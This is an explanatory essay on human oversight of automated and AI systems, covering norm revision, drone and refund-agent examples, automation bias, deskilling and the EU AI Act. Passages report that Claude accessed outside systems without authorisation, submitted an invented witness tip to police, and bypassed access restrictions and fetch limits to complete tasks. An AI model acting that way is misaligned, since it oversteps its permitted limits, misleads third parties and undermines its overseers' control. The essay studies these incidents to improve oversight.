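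Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had this problem in 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling records for the outside evaluator METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and they found a fourth incident, from January, in that set. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

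The incidents had a different cause. All four happened in tests from the same partner company. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. In contract terms, the assumption was false when the run started. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one change that followed, a program that monitors for a model unexpectedly gaining internet access or trying to escape its test environment. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so Anthropic no longer depends entirely on somebody configuring each test correctly.

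Overseers can easily blame operators too often, because reprimanding a person takes less effort than repairing a drone. A single operator who skips a check may need training, but if four operators skip the same check, it may take too long or require information they don't have.

### The feedback loop in Verdiesen's thesis

Verdiesen's thesis diagrams the whole oversight process, with an arrow from the accountability process back to the stage where people write norms. The thesis first describes this arrow as a gap, then borrows a framework to fill it, which researchers based on the World Bank's experience with citizen feedback. The framework has five parts: the purpose of the feedback, the people who give it and act on it, the process, the tools and the institutional environment.

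The thesis tests this on the armed aircraft scenario that its expert panels discussed. The aircraft attacks three people because facial recognition has reached the required 99% confidence that they are opponents. The review after the mission finds that the confidence was 100% for two of them but only 97% for the third. Independent auditors discover that the aircraft had compared the group's average, which was exactly 99%, with the required level.

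An average protects each person less as the group grows. In a group of ten, for example, nine people at 100% and one at 90% average 99%.

Verdiesen treats the case as a fault in the technical requirements, and the manufacturer modifies the system. But the norm could also be at fault, because "99% confidence" doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each person or to the group. If the people who wrote it meant each person, they should say so. Otherwise the next manufacturer may make the same mistake.

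In the thesis, a weapons review committee then assesses the changed aircraft before it flies again. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful, and at least nine countries have a procedure for this. These procedures differ and mostly apply when armed forces develop or buy something new. Verdiesen argues that autonomous weapons would need such reviews more often, and recommends an international standard.

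The loop has a named body at each stage, so a finding is less likely to be lost between the people who discover a fault and the people who can correct it. However, the loop is untested. Verdiesen calls the application a toy example and leaves validation to later work.

The loop also uses only one kind of feedback, which is whether the system met the criteria that people set before deployment. The thesis sets aside complaints and suggestions as forms of feedback suited to customers. If a drone flies low over a village every evening without breaking a criterion, the loop has no obvious way to take account of the villagers' objections. However, Verdiesen wants the committees to include outsiders such as non-governmental organisations and citizens' groups, who could raise such objections.

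### Three crossings in strong wind

Choosing between possible changes is harder when the cause is uncertain. Suppose that a drone has made 20 flights and crossed a forbidden zone on three of them, each time in strong wind. The overseer looks up all the flights on which the wind was above 10 metres per second and finds six:

| Flight | Wind (m/s) | Planned distance from the zone | Drift towards the zone | Result |
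|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 500 m | 200 m | Clear |
| 7 | 12 | 300 m | 350 m | Crossed |
| 9 | 11 | 600 m | 250 m | Clear |
| 13 | 14 | 500 m | 600 m | Crossed |
| 16 | 13 | 800 m | 450 m | Clear |
| 18 | 15 | 400 m | 650 m | Crossed |

On the other 14 flights, the drone never drifted more than 100 metres. Nine of those routes passed within 700 metres of the zone.

The overseer could set a wind limit, require a wider buffer around the zone, or have the manufacturer repair the drone so that it corrects for wind better. If the drone had drifted just as far on its new routes, and the repair had halved the drift, the changes would have had these effects:

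| Change | Flights refused | Flights rerouted | Crossings prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flights in wind above 10 m/s | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| A 700-metre buffer on every flight | 0 | 14 | 3 |
| A 700-metre buffer only in wind above 10 m/s | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| A repair that halves the drift | 0 | 0 | 3 |

All four would have prevented every crossing, so we can't tell from the three crossings which is best. The wind limit is simple to check, but it would also have stopped three flights that went well. Applying the buffer to every flight would have moved nine routes that were in no danger, and a drone that stays 700 metres away may not get usable photographs of a road beside the zone. A smaller buffer would reduce these problems, but at 500 metres the drone would still have crossed on flights 13 and 18.

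The repair looks best in the table only because the table assumes that the repair works. The operator can't inspect the drone's software, so it has to rely on the manufacturer's claim until the drone has flown in strong wind again. The operator might therefore use the buffer in strong wind now, ask for the repair, and shrink the buffer once test flights away from any real zone have shown how far the repaired drone drifts.

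Is the wind really the cause? If wind made no difference, the chance that all three crossings would fall among the six windy flights is

(6/20) × (5/19) × (4/18) ≈ 1.8%

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the overseer noticed the wind only after seeing the crossings. The three flights could just as easily have shared an operator, a map edition or a time of day. If the overseer looked at ten unrelated features, each present on six of the 20 flights, there is about a 16% chance that all three crossings would share at least one of them.

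The chance of a coincidence also depends on how many windy flights had no crossing. If 12 of the 20 flights had been windy, that chance would rise from 1.8% to 19%. An overseer who reads only the reports of failed flights can't calculate it.

Three cases also give only a very rough estimate of the risk. Half of the windy flights ended in a crossing, but with only six flights, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 12% to 88%. The 14 calm flights are compatible with a crossing rate as high as 19%, so calm weather may not be safe either.

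An overseer needs many flights to find out whether a change has worked. The drone crossed the zone on 15% of its flights, so even if a change had no effect, there would be about a 20% chance of ten flights in a row without a crossing. The overseer would need 19 such flights in a row to bring that chance below 5%. If the change is a wind limit, those flights would provide no evidence about how the drone behaves in wind above the limit.

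### Norms with a trigger and a deadline

The buffer that applies only in strong wind is an example of a conditional norm. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) defines such a norm by a condition that triggers it, a state that it forbids or requires, and a deadline. A run violates a prohibition if the trigger occurs, the forbidden state occurs at the same time or later, and no deadline comes in between. It violates an obligation if the trigger occurs and the deadline arrives before the required state does.

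The same paper examines whether a computer can find such a norm from logs. People first sort the logged runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The computer then looks for a norm that every acceptable run obeys and every unacceptable run violates. This is useful when the people responsible know what outcome they want but can't turn it directly into a rule. For example, a driver can't simply obey "don't collide", but if collisions in the logs always follow very high speeds, a speed limit may serve the purpose.

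For the drone, suppose that the log records only two facts at each reading: whether the wind is strong, and whether the drone is near the zone. Here are three short flights and three possible rules:

| Flight | Sorted as | Never go near the zone | Never fly in strong wind | After strong wind, stay away until it is calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and far, calm and near, calm and far | Acceptable | Violated | Obeyed | Obeyed |
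| Windy and far, calm and far, calm and near | Acceptable | Violated | Violated | Obeyed |
| Windy and far, windy and near | Unacceptable | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Only the conditional norm classifies all three flights as the people did. The second flight complies with it because the drone approached the zone after a calm reading, which is the norm's deadline.

Two yes-or-no facts allow four different readings. Each of a prohibition's three parts can cover any combination of these readings, so there are 2⁴ × 2⁴ × 2⁴ = 4,096 possible prohibitions, and a computer can try them all. Of these, 368 sort the three flights correctly, but they would sort other flights differently. For example, one forbids being near the zone in strong wind at any time. Another forbids it only if the wind was already strong while the drone was far away, so it permits a drone to stay near the zone when the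 wind picks up. The three logged flights provide no basis for choosing between these two norms.

Ten different readings allow about a billion candidate prohibitions, and 20 allow more than a billion billion. Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for both prohibitions and obligations. A computer can quickly check a proposed norm against the logs, but no known method always finds a norm quickly. Such a method would also quickly solve thousands of other hard problems.

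The proof turns one of those problems, called 3SAT, into a set of logs. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds, where a clause might be "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Each variable gets one reading for "true" and one for "false", and additional logs force the norm to treat exactly one of the two as a deadline. Each clause becomes an acceptable log that starts with the trigger, ends with the forbidden state, and has the readings for the clause's three conditions in between. The log obeys the norm only if at least one of those readings is a deadline, which happens exactly when the clause holds. Anyone who could always find the norm quickly could therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

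An organisation may also want the smallest change to an existing norm, because its staff have already accepted that norm. Dell'Anna and colleagues show that this problem is NP-complete too, if a computer can quickly calculate the distance between two norms. The result concerns the hardest cases, so it does not prevent a team with a few dozen logs and a handful of recorded facts from finding the smallest change. But nobody should expect a program to find the best revision for every collection of logs, however large.

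Sometimes no suitable norm exists. Suppose a drone can handle one windy reading before it approaches the zone but not two in a row. A conditional norm depends on which readings occur and in what order, not on how often a reading repeats, so it can't distinguish the two flights. The overseer would have to record another fact, such as how long the wind has been strong.

### Who sorts the runs

A person who knows the purpose of the mission has to sort the runs, rather than the computer, because the log may not contain what makes a run unacceptable. For the drone this could be the officer who ordered the flight, and for the refund agent it could be the shop's manager, after hearing from some customers. Operators who sorted their own runs would have a reason to judge them generously.

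The method requires a norm that fits every run, so a single sorting mistake can seriously affect the result. For example, if two flights have identical logs but the overseer sorts one as acceptable and the other as unacceptable, no norm can fit both and the search must fail. It would be more practical to accept a norm that gets a few runs wrong, and to have two people sort the runs separately and then discuss their disagreements.

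A norm that separates all the harmful recorded runs from the harmless ones may still be a bad rule. If every recorded collision happened in the rain, a ban on windscreen wipers might perfectly separate the collisions from the safe runs, but it would cause more collisions. People need a reason beyond the logs to think that obeying the norm would prevent the harm.

### The false murder tip

Turning a recorded deviation into a rule took much longer in a case that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to recall somebody "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

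Nobody noticed Claude's false tip to the police for ten weeks, until Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October. They called the delay unacceptable. Their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the spam filter prevented the harm, rather than anything Anthropic did before or during the run.

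Part of the cause was a missing rule. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that Claude's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". A program that checked the log for logins, new accounts and purchases would have found nothing wrong. The system was also at fault, because the model invented a witness statement. Banning form submissions would have stopped this tip but wouldn't stop the model from inventing things elsewhere. It might also block harmless actions, since many websites use a form for their search box.

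Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its tool for fetching web pages. In the last two, Claude worked around an existing restriction, so another written rule may not help much. Anthropic calls most of the behaviours it reported "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make this less likely.

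The company also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Like the wind limit, this stops harmless runs along with harmful ones. It is reasonable after a ten-week delay, because a company that can't yet detect deviations promptly can't rely on correcting them afterwards. But the restriction covers only tests, and Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the behaviours also occurred in internal use. Without live access, Anthropic can't test how Claude treats real websites, so it will need realistic copies to find out whether the new training works.

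Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and says it notified every government agency involved. The wider search it described in September looked for incidents as severe as the four break-ins, so it did not rule out faults like the false tip, which was milder and of a different kind. An overseer who finds a new kind of deviation should therefore search the old logs again for others like it.

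### School buses after the recall

In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses because of a fault in a software release. The company repaired the fault, and the norm of stopping for school buses needed no change. Waymo could instead have kept its cars off school routes while buses were running, which would have protected children sooner but meant refusing many harmless trips.

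Police issued 12 citations before the repair, or roughly one a week. If the repair had done nothing and citations had kept arriving at random at that rate, there would still have been about a 14% chance of two weeks without a citation and about a 5% chance of three. Even three clean weeks would be good evidence only if the cars met as many buses as before. American schools close around Christmas, so a clean record over the holidays would not show whether the repair worked. It would be better to count the stopped buses the cars met than the weeks that passed.

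The violations recurred, and the NTSB investigated further incidents with school buses in Austin from January 2026. Either the repair was incomplete or the cars had another fault with the same result. An overseer should keep a deviation open after a repair until the system has met the same situation many times, and reopen the diagnosis if the deviation returns.

### Relaxing a norm until the deviations vanish

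Changing the norm is often the cheapest way to get rid of deviations. Suppose that the drone's overseers count a flight as a deviation if it drifts more than a set distance from its route. They can improve the record of the 20 flights without touching the drone:

| Permitted drift | Flights counted as deviations |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 6 |
| 300 m | 4 |
| 500 m | 2 |
| 700 m | 0 |

Each step may seem reasonable at the time. A flight drifts 250 metres and does no harm, so 300 metres appears safe. Later a flight drifts 450 metres without harm, and 500 metres appears safe too.

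The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke up after launch in January 1986, killing seven people. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, although the design allowed for no damage. Engineers and managers examined the damage each time and judged the risk acceptable, and each safe return made that judgement easier to repeat. Vaughan found that they had mostly followed the organisation's procedures, so enforcing them more strictly would not have prevented these decisions.

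The shuttle launched on an unusually cold morning, and cold makes the seals less flexible. Before the launch, managers had looked for a link between temperature and seal damage, but only among the flights with damaged seals, and had seen no clear pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found a clear pattern when it included the undamaged flights. An overseer who studied only the drone's three crossings, without the other 17 flights, would make the same mistake.

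Relaxing a norm can still be right when obeying it defeats its purpose. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) gives the example of a 10-kilometre road with a speed limit of 15 km/h, where the road's managers want no car to stay longer than 35 minutes. A car that keeps to the limit needs 40 minutes, but at 20 km/h it would need only 30. This is a good reason to relax the limit, however many drivers break it.

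The paper says a revision relaxes a set of norms if everything the old norms permitted remains permitted and something else becomes permitted too. A revision strengthens the norms if the reverse is true. Any other change is an alteration, such as reversing which of two cars must wait at a narrow stretch of road. A norm can be relaxed by narrowing its trigger, narrowing what it prohibits or making its deadline earlier, and the first and last are easy to overlook. For example, "stay 700 metres away in wind above 10 metres per second" becomes weaker if somebody changes the 10 to 14, even though the distance stays the same.

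An organisation can use this definition as a safeguard by running the old and new norms on the same past logs before it adopts a revision. If the new norm stops flagging some runs and flags no additional ones, the revision should count as a relaxation and need approval from somebody who doesn't operate the system. California's approval rule for self-driving cars works in a similar way.

After relaxing the norm, the organisation should also keep counting deviations from the original. Anyone reporting that the drone went from six deviations to none would then have to add that it still drifts more than 100 metres as often as before. The person who proposes the relaxation should write down which purpose it serves and what result would reverse it. It isn't enough to write that the last four flights did no harm, because the shuttle's managers could have written the same about the seals.

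Leaving a norm in place but no longer enforcing it is worse than relaxing it openly. Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that cutting the fine for speeding from 10,000 euros to 5 would have much the same effect on the slow road as raising the limit, because more drivers would exceed it. But the log would then fill with expected violations, and an overseer could easily miss a car doing 90 among all those doing 20.

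## What skill the overseers need

According to Verdiesen and colleagues, users of their drone procedure don't need the technical skills to understand the drone's internal workings, because every norm concerns something they can observe. This seems right for the drone, since a map and a record of the flight are enough to check all three norms.

But the claim covers only the internal workings. Supervisors still need to know a good deal about the task itself, and they need time and authority:

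| Task | What it takes | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing norms | Knowing how the work goes wrong in practice | The shop's norms overlook customers who return an old kettle in a new kettle's box |
| Judging outputs | Knowing what a good result looks like | A reviewer accepts a refund for a "faulty" kettle that only needed descaling |
| Interpreting alarms | Knowing how often the check is wrong, and in which cases | A reviewer stops reading the flags because most were false |
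| Diagnosing deviations | Knowing how the inputs, operator and system affect each other | The shop reprimands a clerk for a fault in the policy service |
| Acting on a finding | Time, and the power to stop the system | A reviewer finds a fault in the morning, but the agent runs again that night |

Manheim and Homewood's opposing view, that oversight generally requires understanding a system's design, applies mainly to diagnosis. Anyone with a map can see that the drone crossed a restricted zone, but it takes an engineer to find out whether its position sensor or its wind correction failed. The overseer and the engineer can be different people. Gaube and colleagues, for example, have domain experts evaluate outputs and developers monitor technical functions. The overseer then needs to know when to call the engineer and which records to hand over.

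Judging outputs is harder to delegate, and recent experiments suggest that people are worse at it than the drone case implies.

### Errors people miss in an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. The agent displays a log of its steps, with explanations and screenshots. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

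In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and could step in at any time. The result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three items in the cart when there were two, and the participant believed the log.

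The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a specification listing the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 390 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
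| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Each summary had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. But the participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows only the agent's steps, which can be sensible even when the agent reads the wrong price at one of them.

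For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked the specification to the full log. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new interface for four and an ordinary display for the other four. The counts below follow from the percentages and averages in the paper:

| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly (of 48) | 35 | 37 |
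| Wrong answers recognised (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after recognising a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface helped participants recognise wrong answers about 15% faster, but they didn't recognise more of them. The two extra correct judgements were about answers that were right. Participants also became more confident, most of all when they were mistaken. With the new interface, they were more confident about the errors they missed than about those they found, so a company shouldn't use reviewers' confidence to decide which verdicts to recheck.

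The green ticks beside the requirements may be part of the cause. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's report, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported it as met. A shop would have the same problem if it let a refund agent fill in its own checklist.

With only twelve participants, the study can't rule out a real improvement in accuracy. It may also overstate how well people check in everyday work. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which several said they wouldn't do outside the study.

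### Planted errors in video ratings

When researchers plant errors, they know how many there are to find. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted errors in the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten aspects, from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which left 26 usable planted errors. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

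The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and with 10% of the sound ones. They caught large errors more often than small ones:

| Size of the planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

The experts failed to reject almost half of the four-point errors, which turn the lowest possible score into the highest or the reverse. They caught undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%). If an overseer of the refund agent caught 44% of deviations, 300 clean runs would be compatible with a deviation rate of about 2.3%, compared with 1% if the check were perfect.

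False alarms matter too. Gaube and colleagues argue that good oversight reduces the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI. If the system is usually right, a reviewer who overturns one sound decision in ten could easily do more harm than good.

The experts revised only 21% of their own scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a sound AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their rating. However, the experts had scored each video before they saw the AI's score, so keeping their own was often the right response to a planted error. The low rate of revision therefore doesn't show that they failed to act on what they noticed.

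All twelve experts also missed an error in one video, where the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The AI flagged the mistake, and one expert commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The participants were experts in teaching but not necessarily in biology, so an organisation that appoints experts as overseers has to check that they know the subject of the outputs they will judge.

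### Doing the job again instead of overseeing it

People who know a job well may still lack the time to check a system that does it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops with three participants each, all of whom had graded student work in computer science or psychology. They had 20 minutes to check the grades an AI had given to 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

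Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. All four groups later agreed that this was inefficient and that they couldn't have finished that way. One participant blamed the layout of the answers, which looked like an ordinary stack of exams and brought back old habits. Others felt useless, bored or unsure what they were responsible for.

On reflection, the groups preferred to check only some answers, but they differed widely in how they chose which ones. Some wanted to check unusual answers and those given no points or full points, because they expected the AI to do worst on these. Others wanted to check the answers of students who had narrowly failed, to protect those students. Some picked the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which would leave errors in the difficult ones. One participant checked the answers with full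 points and felt bad because the only possible correction was to take points away.

The workshops suggest that overseeing a grader requires deciding what to check, a skill that grading doesn't require. A good grader may never have had to draw a random sample or work out how many errors the sample could miss. The workshops don't show which strategy works best, because nobody counted how many grading errors the participants found.

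The participants also designed interfaces. They wanted to sort and filter the answers and see the AI's confidence in each grade. Two groups left out a button for accepting individual grades because it would encourage people to go through every answer again. These are sensible ideas, but the researchers didn't test them.

### What a scientist noticed that the agents did not

At a US X-ray facility, a person who had not worked on the code caught errors that AI agents had missed. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions there in which one scientist guided a team of AI agents as they measured thin films of nanoparticles for more than 50 hours in total. Another AI program later read the complete transcripts to identify who had introduced, noticed and fixed each error.

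The scientist noticed the error in 18%, 8% and 18% of the corrections in the three sessions, not counting the scientist's own errors. The agents noticed most of the others, often by reading code and logs. The scientist tended to notice when a result made no physical sense, usually by looking at a plot.

For example, the scientist had asked the agents to allow steps as small as 0.01 millimetres between measurements, and the lead agent checked the configuration and confirmed the setting. But the scientist looked at the plot of the results and saw that the measured positions still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres. Another agent then found that the program wasn't applying the setting and fixed it.

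This partly supports Verdiesen and colleagues. The scientist fixed only one error across all three sessions and left the rest to the agents, so programming skill mattered little for catching errors. Catching them depended heavily on knowing the experiment, because someone who didn't know what the plot should look like would have seen nothing wrong with the grid.

The scientist also made mistakes, such as giving the agents the wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten, and the agents caught both. Supervisors therefore benefit from a system that can flag possible errors in its instructions, which the surveillance drone can't do once it is in the air.

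These figures come from one scientist at one facility. They also cover only the errors that somebody noticed, so they can't be compared with the 44% that the teaching experts caught. A human annotator who checked samples of the program's findings confirmed between 62% and 86% of them, depending on the type.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people struggle to supervise machines. A company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. The operator can't follow every step of the machine's calculations as it works, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

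Automation also takes away practice that operators need. Designers automate what they can and leave people the parts of the job that are too difficult to automate. Operators' skills fade because they no longer do the routine work, but they need those skills most when something unusual happens and they have to take over. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

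Checking after a run avoids the time pressure, since a reviewer can read a log as slowly as necessary, but it doesn't solve the loss of practice. Someone who reads hundreds of clean logs will probably pay less attention to the next one, and a shop that has used a refund agent for five years may have reviewers who have never decided a refund themselves.

People also tend to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, cites an experiment with 27 radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked them to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI. When the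 suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the figures were very different:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 25% |
| Very experienced | 46% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong.

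Explanations don't reliably protect people from wrong recommendations either. The EDPS describes a study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They chose less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. A refund agent that gives a neat reason for every payment could mislead its reviewer in the same way.

### Evidence that skills fade

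The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas. The clinics still did some examinations without the tool, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after it was introduced.

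| Examinations without AI | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | 648 | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The drop is large for three months, which is one reason to doubt that the doctors had lost an ability they had built up over years. They may have looked less carefully because they had become used to the tool pointing things out. This makes little difference to the patient, but a lapse in attention may not need retraining, as a lost ability would.

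The study was also observational and had no comparison clinics without AI over the same months, so something else may have caused the drop. Workload is an obvious candidate, because the clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period (including those with AI), compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. The patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas to find, although the drop remained when the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and sex.

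The doctors in this study did the examinations themselves, with or without help. Overseers who only read logs get even less practice, so the results may understate the problem for them. To find out, researchers would have to test overseers repeatedly over several years on cases with known answers.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these needs into legal duties for deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work. The duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in education, employment and access to essential services. The exam-grading AI from the workshops would probably count as high-risk, but the shop's refund agent probably wouldn't. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, such as the surveillance drone.

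The European Commission's *Article 26*, which gives the text of the relevant provision, sets out several duties that correspond to parts of before-and-after supervision:

- The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.
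- It must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use.
- It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

Six months may be too short a time to keep logs if they are needed to investigate a new kind of fault. Anthropic found its January security incident only in August, so a company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the evidence.

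Article 26 doesn't define "necessary" competence or require an examination or a set number of training hours. Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, but a person can be aware of the bias and still be subject to it.

These duties don't apply yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) of the European Parliament and Council postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, less than a week before the original date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

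| High-risk systems | New start date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in education or employment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment left the duty on competence and authority as it was, judging by the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

### Time and authority

The EDPS guidance isn't legally binding, but it is much more specific than Article 26 about what overseers need. It recommends that their training cover how the system works, where it fails, how to respond to its most common failures, which tools they can use to intervene, and which kind of error is worse. A bank might tell its staff to avoid blocking legitimate payments, while a hospital would be more concerned about missing a cancer. Where there is no clearly right answer, overseers also need criteria for a good decision.

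The guidance also calls for enough time, which Article 26 doesn't explicitly mention. Participants in Microsoft's third study took nearly four minutes per answer. At that speed, a reviewer could judge just over 100 answers in a seven-hour day, and would still miss many of the wrong ones.

Overseers can also have formal authority that they can't use in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Staff could override its choice, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Training staff to recognise errors would have achieved little where managers didn't want them corrected.

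Overseers' loyalties can also affect their decisions. The EDPS cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If an overseer's employer benefits from a deviation, it may therefore be better for someone outside the team that benefits to make the final decision.

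The guidance is mainly about real-time oversight. When there are too many decisions to review, it allows checking a sample afterwards, but warns that the harm may already have happened and that people outside the sample may never learn of an error in their case. It therefore recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is uncertain, and making sure the sample covers different groups of people.

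### Training and tools that help

The EDPS recommends showing overseers examples of the system's failures, and some experimental evidence supports this. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had people run a simulated life-support system with an automated fault finder. Those who had experienced its failures in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. However, some people who had experienced failures in training still followed a wrong diagnosis.

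Organisations can continue this training on the job by planting errors. Airport security scanners use Threat Image Projection, which occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener learns immediately whether they caught it. The guidance recommends the technique to keep people alert when real failures are rare, but gives no figures on how well it works.

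For the refund agent, the shop could add invented runs with known deviations to the logs that a reviewer reads. This would measure what share of deviations the reviewer catches, which the shop can't learn from real logs. If the reviewer found 13 of 30 planted deviations, the shop could estimate a catch rate of 43%, although the true rate could be from about 27% to 61%. The invented runs should resemble real faults in kind and size. Otherwise, a reviewer who catches only glaring errors would score too high.

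Without such a test, it is hard to tell whether overseers agree with a system because it is usually right or because they have stopped questioning it. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, which could have either explanation.

Overseers can also reduce automation bias by deciding each case before they see the system's answer. The shop's reviewer would read a customer's claim, write down a suitable refund, and only then look at what the agent paid. This is slow, as the workshop participants found when they regraded the exams, so it makes more sense for a small random sample than for every case. Deciding first also gives reviewers regular practice at the original task, which may slow the loss of skill.

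Tools can help by directing overseers' attention to particular cases or facts. The fairness monitor of Biewer and colleagues, for example, shows the overseer two similar applicants with very different scores, which is easier to judge than one score alone. In the Microsoft studies, participants particularly liked the list of the agent's assumptions. One listed assumption was that a family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price at the aquarium. This might never appear in a log of the agent's actions, because the agent took no action on it.

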